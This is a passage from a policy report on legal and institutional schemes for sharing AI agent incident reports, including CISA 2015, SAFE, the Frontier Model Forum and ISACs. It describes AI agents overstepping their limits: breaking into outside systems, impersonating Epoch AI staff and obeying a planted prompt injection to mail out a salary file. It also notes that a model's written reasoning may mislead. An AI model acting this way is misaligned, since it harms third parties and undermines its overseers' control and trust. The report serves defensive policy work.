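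Suppose, in the same example, that 3 of the 5 units a report's author loses are legal risk, and a new law removes that risk. The author still loses 2 units and gains nothing directly, so the law alone produces no reports. But the minimum chance of the group surviving that makes honesty worthwhile falls from 56 to 22 per cent, so a group that is less likely to last can still work.

### Competition law

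US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition, and exchanging sensitive business information can count as evidence of such an agreement. This concerns security groups because many of their members are competitors. In a joint policy statement in April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to reassure them that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the material is usually technical and limited in kind. This covers incident reports and the signatures of known attacks, but sharing current or future prices, output or business plans could still raise concerns.

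The agencies built on a letter from 2000 in which the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan to exchange information about attacks, even in real time. The institute had promised to keep prices, purchasing and future products out of the discussions. Any organisation can still ask for such a "business review letter" before it starts sharing information.

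The 2014 statement apparently still stands. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, alluded to it in September 2026 while inviting AI developers to bring him their concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department is also reportedly considering new guidance for AI. But the statement relied on the agencies' general guidelines for collaboration between competitors, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) stressed that it did not signal a retreat from them. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement only in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The old guidelines included a safety zone for collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of a market, but a group of the leading AI developers would presumably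 have exceeded that share.

Agency statements do not bind private plaintiffs or state enforcers, although courts may find them persuasive. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. The Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) traces the claim to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the other chief executives' same-day public replies. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption.

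The suit is about the pace of development, which has little to do with exchanging attack signatures. A security group could still end up discussing development pace, though. Suppose two developers learn that the same injection works on both their models. They can exchange the injection text and a test for it with little antitrust risk, and each can decide alone to delay its next release. But if they agree that neither will release a model until both have a fix, they have made an agreement on output, which a safety motive does not automatically excuse.

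The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust specialists in November, and most opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns but saw value in guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one of them, anonymously, on the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. For ordinary exchanges of threat information, competition law is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, since a group can write an agenda that excludes commercial subjects and ask for a review letter.

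### Lawsuits, contracts and reputation

A written report shows when a company knew about a problem, and a plaintiff's lawyer can use that date against the company if it is slow to fix the problem. A regulator may treat a voluntary admission as grounds to start an investigation. California's complaint against OpenAI relies in part on what the company allegedly admitted about losing control of its agents, and lawyers at other developers have surely noticed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage.

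Privacy makes it harder to share details of attacks on agents than of attacks on most older software. A traditional warning might contain a hostile network address and the fingerprint of a malicious file, neither of which reveals much about the victim. To explain why an agent emailed a salary file to an outsider, a company may need to show a worker's request, a supplier's document and everything else the model read. Some of that belongs to customers, whose contracts may forbid disclosure. Some customers also insist that the model's developer keep no records, which leaves the developer with nothing to share. A company can remove names and replace the salary file with a dummy, but this takes skill, and careless editing can remove the detail that made the attack succeed.

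Fear of embarrassment also discourages sharing. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more misconduct by its agents than one that doesn't, and will look worse when newspapers compare the totals. Anonymous reports offer limited protection. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement began with six companies, so a member reading an anonymous report has five possible authors to consider, and the technical details will often narrow the list.

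Groups can reduce some of these risks by contract. The forum's agreement lists the purposes for which a recipient may use a report, such as improving safeguards or testing models, and is designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. But an agreement among members cannot bind courts or customers.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

In December 2015, Congress passed the main US law on this subject, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. It is usually called CISA 2015, and the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is also called CISA. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which are information that describes or identifies a threat, such as a method of getting past a security control, and "defensive measures", which detect, prevent or mitigate threats.

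Companies that share such material with each other or with the government get several protections. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists exemptions from antitrust liability and from liability for monitoring their own systems or disclosing personal information related to a threat. Shared material is exempt from freedom of information requests, and companies do not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection by sharing it. The Act also restricts how federal agencies may use it.

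A company gets this protection only if it follows the Act's procedures, for example by removing personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. The protection covers only the sharing itself, so an employee whose salary leaked can still sue over the leak. The Act also expressly leaves existing contracts in place, so a confidentiality clause with a customer still applies.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods.

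| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the law that ended the shutdown |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a funding law that also covered the earlier gaps retroactively |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a temporary funding law |

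Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal of the Act because he wants it to include limits on government pressure on social media companies. Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, update the sharing procedures and add a definition of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the section.

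In early December 2026 the Act was still in force but due to expire within days. On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package of temporary government funding and possibly the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). Temporary funding laws have extended the Act before, and the defence bill could extend it for a decade. Thune had yet to release a text, and a dispute over the war with Iran threatened both measures. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that lawmakers were increasingly anxious that the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades. If nothing passes, the next Congress will take up the question under Democratic control, and Paul will no longer chair the committee.

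Experience during the lapses only partly supports industry groups' claim that the Act is indispensable. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* suggests that the 2025 lapse had a limited effect on sharing. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attackers, said that sharing had not changed much without a long-term law. However, he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. The lapses were short and companies had reason to expect a renewal, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a permanent loss. Daniel's concern is relevant to the new groups for AI agents, which consist largely of organisations that are only starting to share.

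### Does the Act cover an agent's behaviour?

Congress wrote the Act's definitions with human hackers and ordinary software in mind. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. The poisoned price list easily fits this definition, since its author was trying to get past the victim's controls. A break-in by a runaway agent also fits, at least from the point of view of the company it entered.

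Findings about a model's tendencies are harder to classify under the Act. Suppose a developer discovers that its model takes severely harmful actions in 30 per cent of runs of a simulated exercise. Nobody has attacked anything, but the developer could argue that the tendency is a security vulnerability, which the Act defines broadly as an attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help to defeat a security control. The argument is reasonable, though a cautious lawyer might not rely on it to justify sharing an account of how the model was trained. Coverage is even more doubtful when an agent deletes a customer's files using only the permissions it was given, because it is unclear whether anything unauthorised took place.

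Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would "absolutely" benefit from an update. He gives the example of distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model by asking it millions of questions. The Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, and the rival may have done little more than that. Section 1706 would define AI, but that definition doesn't by itself settle whether a model's undesirable behaviour counts as a threat.

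### The argument over a safe harbour for AI

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from specified liability if it acts in a specified way, for example by sharing a report. The gaps in the 2015 Act are the main reason for wanting one specific to AI. It would let a developer describe a near miss or a worrying test result without first asking its lawyers whether a model's behaviour is a cyber threat indicator. Private bodies cannot supply this protection, and the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange has no safe harbour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want the Department of Homeland Security to establish an AI version of the sector-wide exchanges called ISACs, but legislators would have to create a safe harbour for that too.

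Opponents fear that a safe harbour would protect carelessness. Suppose a developer can either spend 20 units to isolate a test environment properly or skip isolation and face an even chance of a break-in that costs it 50 in damages. The expected damages are 25, so the developer pays for isolation. If filing a report cost 5 units and cancelled the damages, the expected cost of skipping isolation would fall to 2.5 units, and the developer would save the 20 by skipping it. There would be more reports, but also more break-ins. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, made a related point when she insisted that current law contains no exemption for AI.

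A narrower rule could protect a company's report while leaving the company liable for its conduct. Congress did roughly this for hospitals in 2005. Reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations are confidential and mostly unusable in court. The patient's original medical record is not protected, so an injured patient can still use it to prove negligence. Under a similar rule for AI agents, victims could use the developer's logs in court but not the candid analysis it wrote for its competitors.

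This seems better for the public, but it offers the company less. Companies often most fear a lawsuit over the incident itself, and even a confidential report may alert people who know where to look. Legislators could offer somewhat more, such as lower regulatory fines for firms that report promptly and tell the victims, unless the firm was reckless. They would then have to decide what counts as recklessness when a developer's model carried on despite signs that its target was real.

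### The White House task force and the missing agency

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society. At a meeting on 12 November, its members discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety failures and exchange security information. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief and the task force's second-in-command, said work on the standards was advancing, CNA reported. The members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

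The administration's account of the meeting links the immunity to infrastructure operators and the reporting standards to developers. A developer could therefore have to meet a new standard without gaining any new protection, while a bank attacked by that developer's agent could share information under immunity. Neither plan mentions an ordinary office firm with a poisoned price list. The plans were still under discussion, though, and the task force may well extend the protection before it proposes anything. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, observed that without the 2015 Act, "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds", so even a good reporting standard would depend on Congress.

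The announcement gave no visible role to CISA, the federal cyber agency. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as "nowhere to be seen". This matters because CISA already works with infrastructure operators and will receive the incident reports that federal law will soon require from them. Daniel said the agency was also issuing fewer alerts because of lower staffing and budgets.

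Other parts of the government have begun to take on this work. The Treasury runs Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities. Several industry associations told House leaders in July that the programme would be at risk without the 2015 Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Companies may soon have to work out which of several federal offices to report to.

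### Duties to report

Legislators can also make reporting compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes reporting, in which a company must notify an authority after a defined event, from sharing, in which companies continuously exchange findings in several directions. The table lists the laws most relevant to agents. Its entry on the coming US rule is based on National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

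| Law | Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury or death | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
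| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for details |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, probably from early 2027 | Most larger companies in 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms |

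Many of the agent incidents of 2026 would fit these categories badly. California's definition mostly requires physical injury or a catastrophe, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The known break-ins caused no reported injuries. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers can argue about which applies to an exercise that was meant to be sealed off from the internet but was connected to it. The US infrastructure rule puts the duty on the attacked company, which may not know that the intruder was an agent.

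Wider definitions would catch more, but the forum warns that a flood of minor reports would hide the serious ones. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. Its members have an obvious interest in this position because they would have to file the reports, but it has some merit. When an agent writes a harmful script and never runs it, an authority has little to act on, but other developers can learn a good deal from the case.

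Compulsory reporting can also discourage voluntary sharing. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the 24-hour reporting period begins when a maker becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. A message from another member of its security group could make a tool maker aware, so a nervous legal department might prefer not to receive such messages. The forum advises designing exchanges so that taking part does not accidentally trigger a reporting duty. No group can fully guarantee this, because the deadline depends on what the company knows, however it found out.

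A report to an authority may not reach other companies either. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports in that state and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. A firm that uses the same document tool as the victim would learn of the poisoned price list many months too late, and only if the incident was serious enough to require a report.

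## Exchanging reports of incidents and threats

A sharing channel is meant to warn other firms within days about something like the poisoned price list. Companies send reports to a central point, where analysts put them into a form the other members can use. AI companies had two main schemes for this in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum runs a private exchange among six leading developers. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August, would include far more companies but does not seem to have started. Both resemble older systems in banking and aviation, whose operators have had decades to learn what makes people report.

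### From a report to a warning

At the firm whose agent mailed out its salary file, someone fills in a form recording what the worker asked for, what the agent read, which tools it called and where the file went. This first step, intake, should also be open to victims, because the owner of a damaged system may notice the problem before the agent's owner does. In October 2026, during an outside safety evaluation, agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI published its own account, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

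An analyst then checks whether the event happened and whether anyone else has reported it. Ten reports may describe ten separate attacks or a single malicious price list sent to ten firms. Some reports may be false. A vendor could file one to discredit a rival's product, or an attacker could file one to get every member to block a harmless address. Reports of prompt injection carry an extra danger because the evidence includes the injection itself. If the exchange uses an AI agent to sort its mail, an injection in an attached price list could work on that agent too.

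Checking reports takes labour. In autumn 2026, developers and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of questionable actions by AI models. If 20,000 of those cases reached an exchange and each took an analyst two hours, the work would occupy more than 20 people for a year. An exchange therefore needs either a threshold that excludes trivial cases or a way to sample them.

Analysts should remove identifying details only after the check, because afterwards nobody can ask the reporter questions. Deleting the firm's name is often not enough. Suppose the exchange has 120 members, of which 30 use the document tool named in the report. Five of those buy from suppliers of the kind described, and one of the five told its staff about a leak that week. Together, these details identify the firm, even though none of them does so alone. The analyst can write "December" for the date and "an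 office firm" for the victim. The name of the document tool is harder to leave out, because the other 29 users need it. The analyst could write two versions, a full one for the tool's maker and a vaguer one for everyone else.

The analysts also compare reports to find a common cause. If four firms report agents that obeyed hidden text, and all four used the same document tool, the tool's maker can change it to remove invisible text. If they used four different tools, the weakness probably lies in how agents treat outside material in general.

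The exchange can publish what it learns as alerts or as lessons. An alert goes out within hours or days and contains details a security team can use at once, such as the address that received the salary file. A lesson may take months and describes the attack pattern and the control that would have stopped it. Alerts about agents are likely to become outdated quickly because an attacker can reword an injection in seconds, but a control such as holding back mail to unfamiliar addresses would still work after the rewording.

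### How banks warn each other

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a standing body through which companies in one sector exchange threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods that helps others detect or block them. ISACs originated in a directive President Clinton signed in May 1998. His advisers worried that attackers could disable the computers behind power, banking and transport, most of which private companies owned. The directive encouraged those companies to set up a centre that would gather reports, remove sensitive details and pass on the results. It suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model. The sectors built separate centres instead of a single shared one.

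The financial sector's information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999 and now has roughly 5,000 member firms in dozens of countries, which pay dues according to their size. A bank that finds a fake payment site or a new piece of malware posts the details on a secure portal, under its own name or anonymously. FS-ISAC's analysts add what they know from other members and send out an alert. FS-ISAC sends some of the material in a machine-readable format, so that a bank's systems can block a hostile address before anyone reads the report. It shares the rest through written alerts, chat channels and regular calls.

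Members use the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour scheme common in computer security, to label what they share. Red material is only for the individuals who receive it. Amber material may go to colleagues and clients who need it, green to the wider security community and clear to anyone. The labels have no special legal force, but they let a bank tell recipients how widely they may share a report.

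In September 2012, a group began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic, one bank after another, for months. Banks attacked early could describe the traffic through FS-ISAC, and those attacked later could prepare their filters. The system suited these attacks because the attackers were the same each time and their targets were alike. Unlike AI developers, who compete on safety, banks also seldom advertise that they are harder to hack than their rivals.

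A bigger difference is that a developer reporting a break-in by its own model is admitting fault, whereas a bank reporting a flood of hostile traffic is a victim and its reputation will suffer little. ISACs offer less guidance on how to get companies to report their own failures, so SAFE draws on aviation for that.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

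The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report near misses. Pilots had good reason to be wary of reporting to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

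A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a detachable strip that has their name on it. Analysts read the report and may call the sender with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, keeping no copy of the name. The public database gives the time only as a month and a six-hour period of the day. If a hazard needs quick attention, NASA alerts the FAA or the airport without identifying the sender. According to *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the web-agent company TinyFish, NASA has received more than a million reports without a single breach of a sender's identity.

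Under this immunity, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, filed a report within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the reports themselves in enforcement. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

### The draft of SAFE

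The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft on 4 August as a request for comments. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other alliance members wrote it and want SAFE to accept model developers, companies that deploy agents, their customers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) also lists cloud, hosting and tool providers, and firms that run evaluations. Including evaluation firms is useful because many of the year's break-ins began in tests that an outside firm had set up.

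Joining would be voluntary, but members would then have duties. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would have to report three kinds of event:

- An AI system gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

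Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Muncaster that he expects these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary but fails to cross it never makes the news.

Such concrete definitions leave a company less room to decide that an event does not count. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI knew but stayed silent. The company later said the activity was not a security incident, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Under SAFE, the test would have been whether the agents exploited somebody else's system without permission, and it seems they did.

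Under SAFE, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member would have to report a break-in even if the model, or the people running it, believed the target was simulated. Without this rule, SAFE would miss many of the cases that prompted it, because Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. The company that was broken into loses the same data either way. A model's intentions are also hard to establish afterwards, because its written reasoning can be misleading.

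In aviation, intent affects only whether the person reporting gets immunity. A pilot may report a deliberate violation but will get no protection from the penalty. SAFE's drafters could leave intent out because they had no power to grant immunity. If legislators add a safe harbour, someone will have to decide which break-ins were honest mistakes.

### The evidence and who sees it

After a reportable event, a member would preserve the prompts, the trace of the agent's steps, its tool calls, the logs and the configuration. THE Journal's account of the draft also mentions the model and safeguard versions, the identities and credentials the agent used, any human approvals and a complete timeline. In the price list case, these records would show that the hidden paragraph reached the model as ordinary text and that nobody had to approve the outgoing mail.

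Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, told Axios that the harness is the agent's "flight recorder". The comparison is helpful but mixes up two institutions. NASA's system relies on voluntary written reports, whereas flight recorders are used by accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, which has legal powers to obtain them. SAFE's drafters want both candid reports and recorded evidence, but would have to get them without either agency's legal powers.

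The evidence rules also have practical problems. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* points out that a list of required evidence determines which incidents the institution recognises. A firm that keeps no traces may be unable to show what happened. Stored prompts and credentials would attract thieves, so a member should cancel an exposed password before filing it as evidence.

Analysts would review the whole system around the agent, including its suppliers. They would routinely ask whether a cloud, data, tool or evaluation partner had undone a control that the member was counting on, a question that fits the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner well. For unintended access to real systems, the draft lists possible recommendations such as blocking network traffic by default, allowing only named targets, having someone independent check the isolation, and automatically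 stopping an agent when it is unclear what it is allowed to do. Security engineers have known about most of these measures for years, but twenty similar cases from different companies might persuade more of them to act.

Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers", without directing the work. A company's lawyers will want to know whether the observers see the confidential reports or only the findings, because a regulator cannot easily disregard a report it has read, and the draft does not change regulators' legal rights. NASA solved this problem for pilots by withholding the names of people who submitted reports from the FAA.

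### Five deadlines for one incident

Suppose a travel company's agent reads a hotel web page that contains a prompt injection. The agent logs in to the hotel's booking system with a staff password it found in an old email, then copies the passport details of 200 of the travel company's customers to an outside site. An engineer discovers this at 10 a.m. on Thursday 3 December 2026. The table applies SAFE's proposed periods, counted from discovery. Axios reported most of these periods, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported the 72 hours for customers.

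| What the travel company must do | Period | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the hotel | As soon as possible | 3 December, if the engineer can reach someone |
| Tell the 200 customers | 72 hours after a credible exposure | Sunday 6 December, 10 a.m. |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days | Wednesday 9 December |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days | Saturday 2 January 2027 |
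| Report on repairs | 90 days | Wednesday 3 March 2027 |

The order rightly puts the people at risk first. But SAFE might not hear of the case until the sixth day, and its analysts would then have to check the report, so other travel companies whose agents had read the same page could wait a week or more for a warning. FS-ISAC, by contrast, can pass on a hostile address the same day. SAFE's timetable suits learning from incidents better than stopping an attack in progress.

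Thirty days is also short for a large investigation. Frontier Model Forum staff warned in May that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the root cause by then. SAFE partly avoids this by asking for preliminary facts first and making publication subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. Companies in a lawsuit would probably invoke those constraints often.

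The deadlines could have sped up the reporting of OpenAI's June break-in at the Australian health portal, but not its discovery. OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing 50 petabytes of data, and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A SAFE member that identified the breach as late as 31 August would have had to report it to the exchange by 4 September, and to Australia as soon as possible. OpenAI's Chris Lehane accepted that the company should have been much faster.

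However, no deadline would have been missed in the weeks between June and August, because nobody had discovered anything. The deadlines run from discovery, so they never start for a company that never searches its records. "Discovery" is also open to interpretation. Lehane said OpenAI contacts an organisation when it is "confident" that it has found something, and noted that some people want a deep analysis first while others want to know at once. US securities rules give listed companies four business days to report a serious cyber incident, starting when the company decides that the incident is material. If SAFE's members could choose their starting point in the same way, the deadlines would constrain them much less.

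### What SAFE lacks

Pilots who report to NASA have confidentiality, limited immunity and a neutral operator. SAFE offers partial confidentiality, no immunity and only a promise of a neutral operator.

A member's reports to the exchange would be confidential, but the member would usually have to publish a factual account a month later. NASA never asks this of pilots. The public account would help customers and researchers, but it would make the confidentiality of the first report less valuable to the company. Members would also get no immunity, and TinyFish notes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member had preserved for the common good. Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy security chief, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but the organisations NVIDIA was talking to may not be those with the most to disclose.

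The drafters recommend that no single vendor or part of the industry control SAFE's findings. The alliance's new host, the Linux Foundation, is funded partly by its members' dues. Funding from an interested party need not disqualify an operator. The FAA pays for NASA's system, but NASA would survive without the FAA's support. A university or a national laboratory could perhaps fill the same role for AI.

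SAFE also differs from NASA's system in who reports. NASA takes reports from individuals, so a co-pilot can describe a near miss that the airline would rather not disclose. SAFE's main duties fall on companies, so an engineer whose managers decide that an event is not reportable may have nowhere to report it. Letting employees file reports themselves, with their names removed, would bring SAFE closer to the NASA system that inspired it. Companies would probably object strongly, and the change would need careful rules about trade secrets.

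SAFE's biggest weakness may be its membership. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta caused nearly all the known break-ins of 2026, and none of the four companies belonged to the alliance that autumn. SAFE could have learned of the year's worst events only from victims, such as Hugging Face, which is a member. When a questioner in Prague suggested that the alliance might be a symbolic gesture, NVIDIA's Mark Weatherford replied that its success depended on its participants, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

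SAFE also seems to have moved slowly since August. In September the Open Secure AI Alliance still listed the draft on its website as a current request for comments. By early December there was no public sign that anyone had revised or adopted it.

### What six developers share in private

The four missing companies do exchange reports with each other. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all six of its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to the most capable models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

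- **Vulnerabilities.** Flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- **Threats.** Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern.** Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

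The exchange is deliberately narrow in scope. It clearly covers a jailbreak that works on several models, but probably not a badly configured mail tool at an office firm, so the price list case would mostly fall outside it. The forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, and companies that only deploy agents are not in the exchange.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year. The forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and computer security questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. It planned to try sharing with non-members next, starting with other leading AI developers.

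All of this is plausible, but outsiders can verify almost none of it. The forum has not said how many items its members exchanged, how quickly, or whether all six contributed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, noted in November 2025 that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. The forum has since published more, including the list of permitted uses and a statement that sharing led to concrete improvements, but no example that anyone could check. It could release annual counts for each category and the typical delay between finding a flaw and sharing it without revealing anything useful to attackers.

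Journalists revealed the most specific exchange known to the public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the forum to detect Chinese competitors who copied their models by harvesting the output. This shows that rivals can cooperate when they want to, but this kind of sharing is easy because all three were victims and none had to admit a mistake.

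Model copying also fits the agreement a little awkwardly. The forum says the sharing is meant to manage risks to national security and public safety, but the most obvious harm to the companies from copying is commercial. They could argue that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, or that harvesting is a form of unauthorised access. Both arguments are reasonable, but so little has been published that outsiders cannot tell how broadly the members have interpreted the agreement's categories.

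Sharing reports is harder when a company has to disclose its own failures. A break-in by a model acting on its own would seem to fit the third category. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all signed the agreement more than a year before their models' break-ins became public. It is not publicly known whether any of them used it to warn the others about badly isolated test environments.

### Does AI need its own ISAC?

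In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI ISAC to share information about AI threats across the critical infrastructure sectors. Banerjee and Aarne were still asking the department for one in 2026, and none appears to be running. A related proposal would designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes an August report recommending that the cyber agency CISA lead the protection of models and data centres. The designation would give AI companies access to a range of federal services, and an ISAC would complement it.

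An AI ISAC could serve either AI developers or all organisations that use agents. An ISAC for developers would resemble the forum's exchange, but with more companies and closer government ties. An ISAC for all organisations that use agents would cover most of the economy, and a bank whose agent went wrong would have to choose between reporting to it and to FS-ISAC, or write two reports. ISACs work partly because their members run similar systems and face the same attackers, which is true of banks but hardly of everyone with an AI agent.

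Giving the work to existing ISACs would be cheaper. Technology companies have had one, the IT-ISAC, since 2000. For years it hosted a special interest group for food and agriculture companies, which became a separate ISAC in 2023 once it had enough members and work. AI developers could also start as a group within the IT-ISAC. Banks and hospitals would keep reporting to their own ISACs, which would pass anything about a model's behaviour to the AI group.

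Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standardised reports from users and send each one to every affected company in the supply chain, because a flaw in one AI system is often present in others. Such a centre would be better than an ISAC at getting reports to the people who can fix the flaw, and it would accept reports from people who could never join an ISAC, but it would be less useful to a bank that wants to know who is currently attacking it.

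The US government already has a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the clearinghouse's staff check software flaws, keep companies from duplicating work on them and help to fix the most urgent. But it is built for flaws in code and would be less useful for problems with an agent's behaviour.

Companies can also publish their own accounts of incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework under which its researchers report misbehaviour by models to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company published six cases alongside the framework and hopes others will adopt similar standards. Publishing this way is quick and needs no new institution, but it leaves the company to assess its own incidents.

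GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably lead to independent investigation. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside body to investigate. An ISAC would not provide that independent investigation, because its analysts depend on what members tell them. A better model is the air accident investigator, who can demand a flight recorder, but only legislators could create such a role for AI.

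All these schemes have trouble detecting agents that run on freely available models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto experiment in which researchers showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads between machines. They also note that about half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. When someone runs an agent on their own machine, no developer holds the logs and there may be no company to join an exchange. Reports would have to come from victims, researchers and ordinary users, which is why Matias and Zhang want reporting independent of the leading developers.

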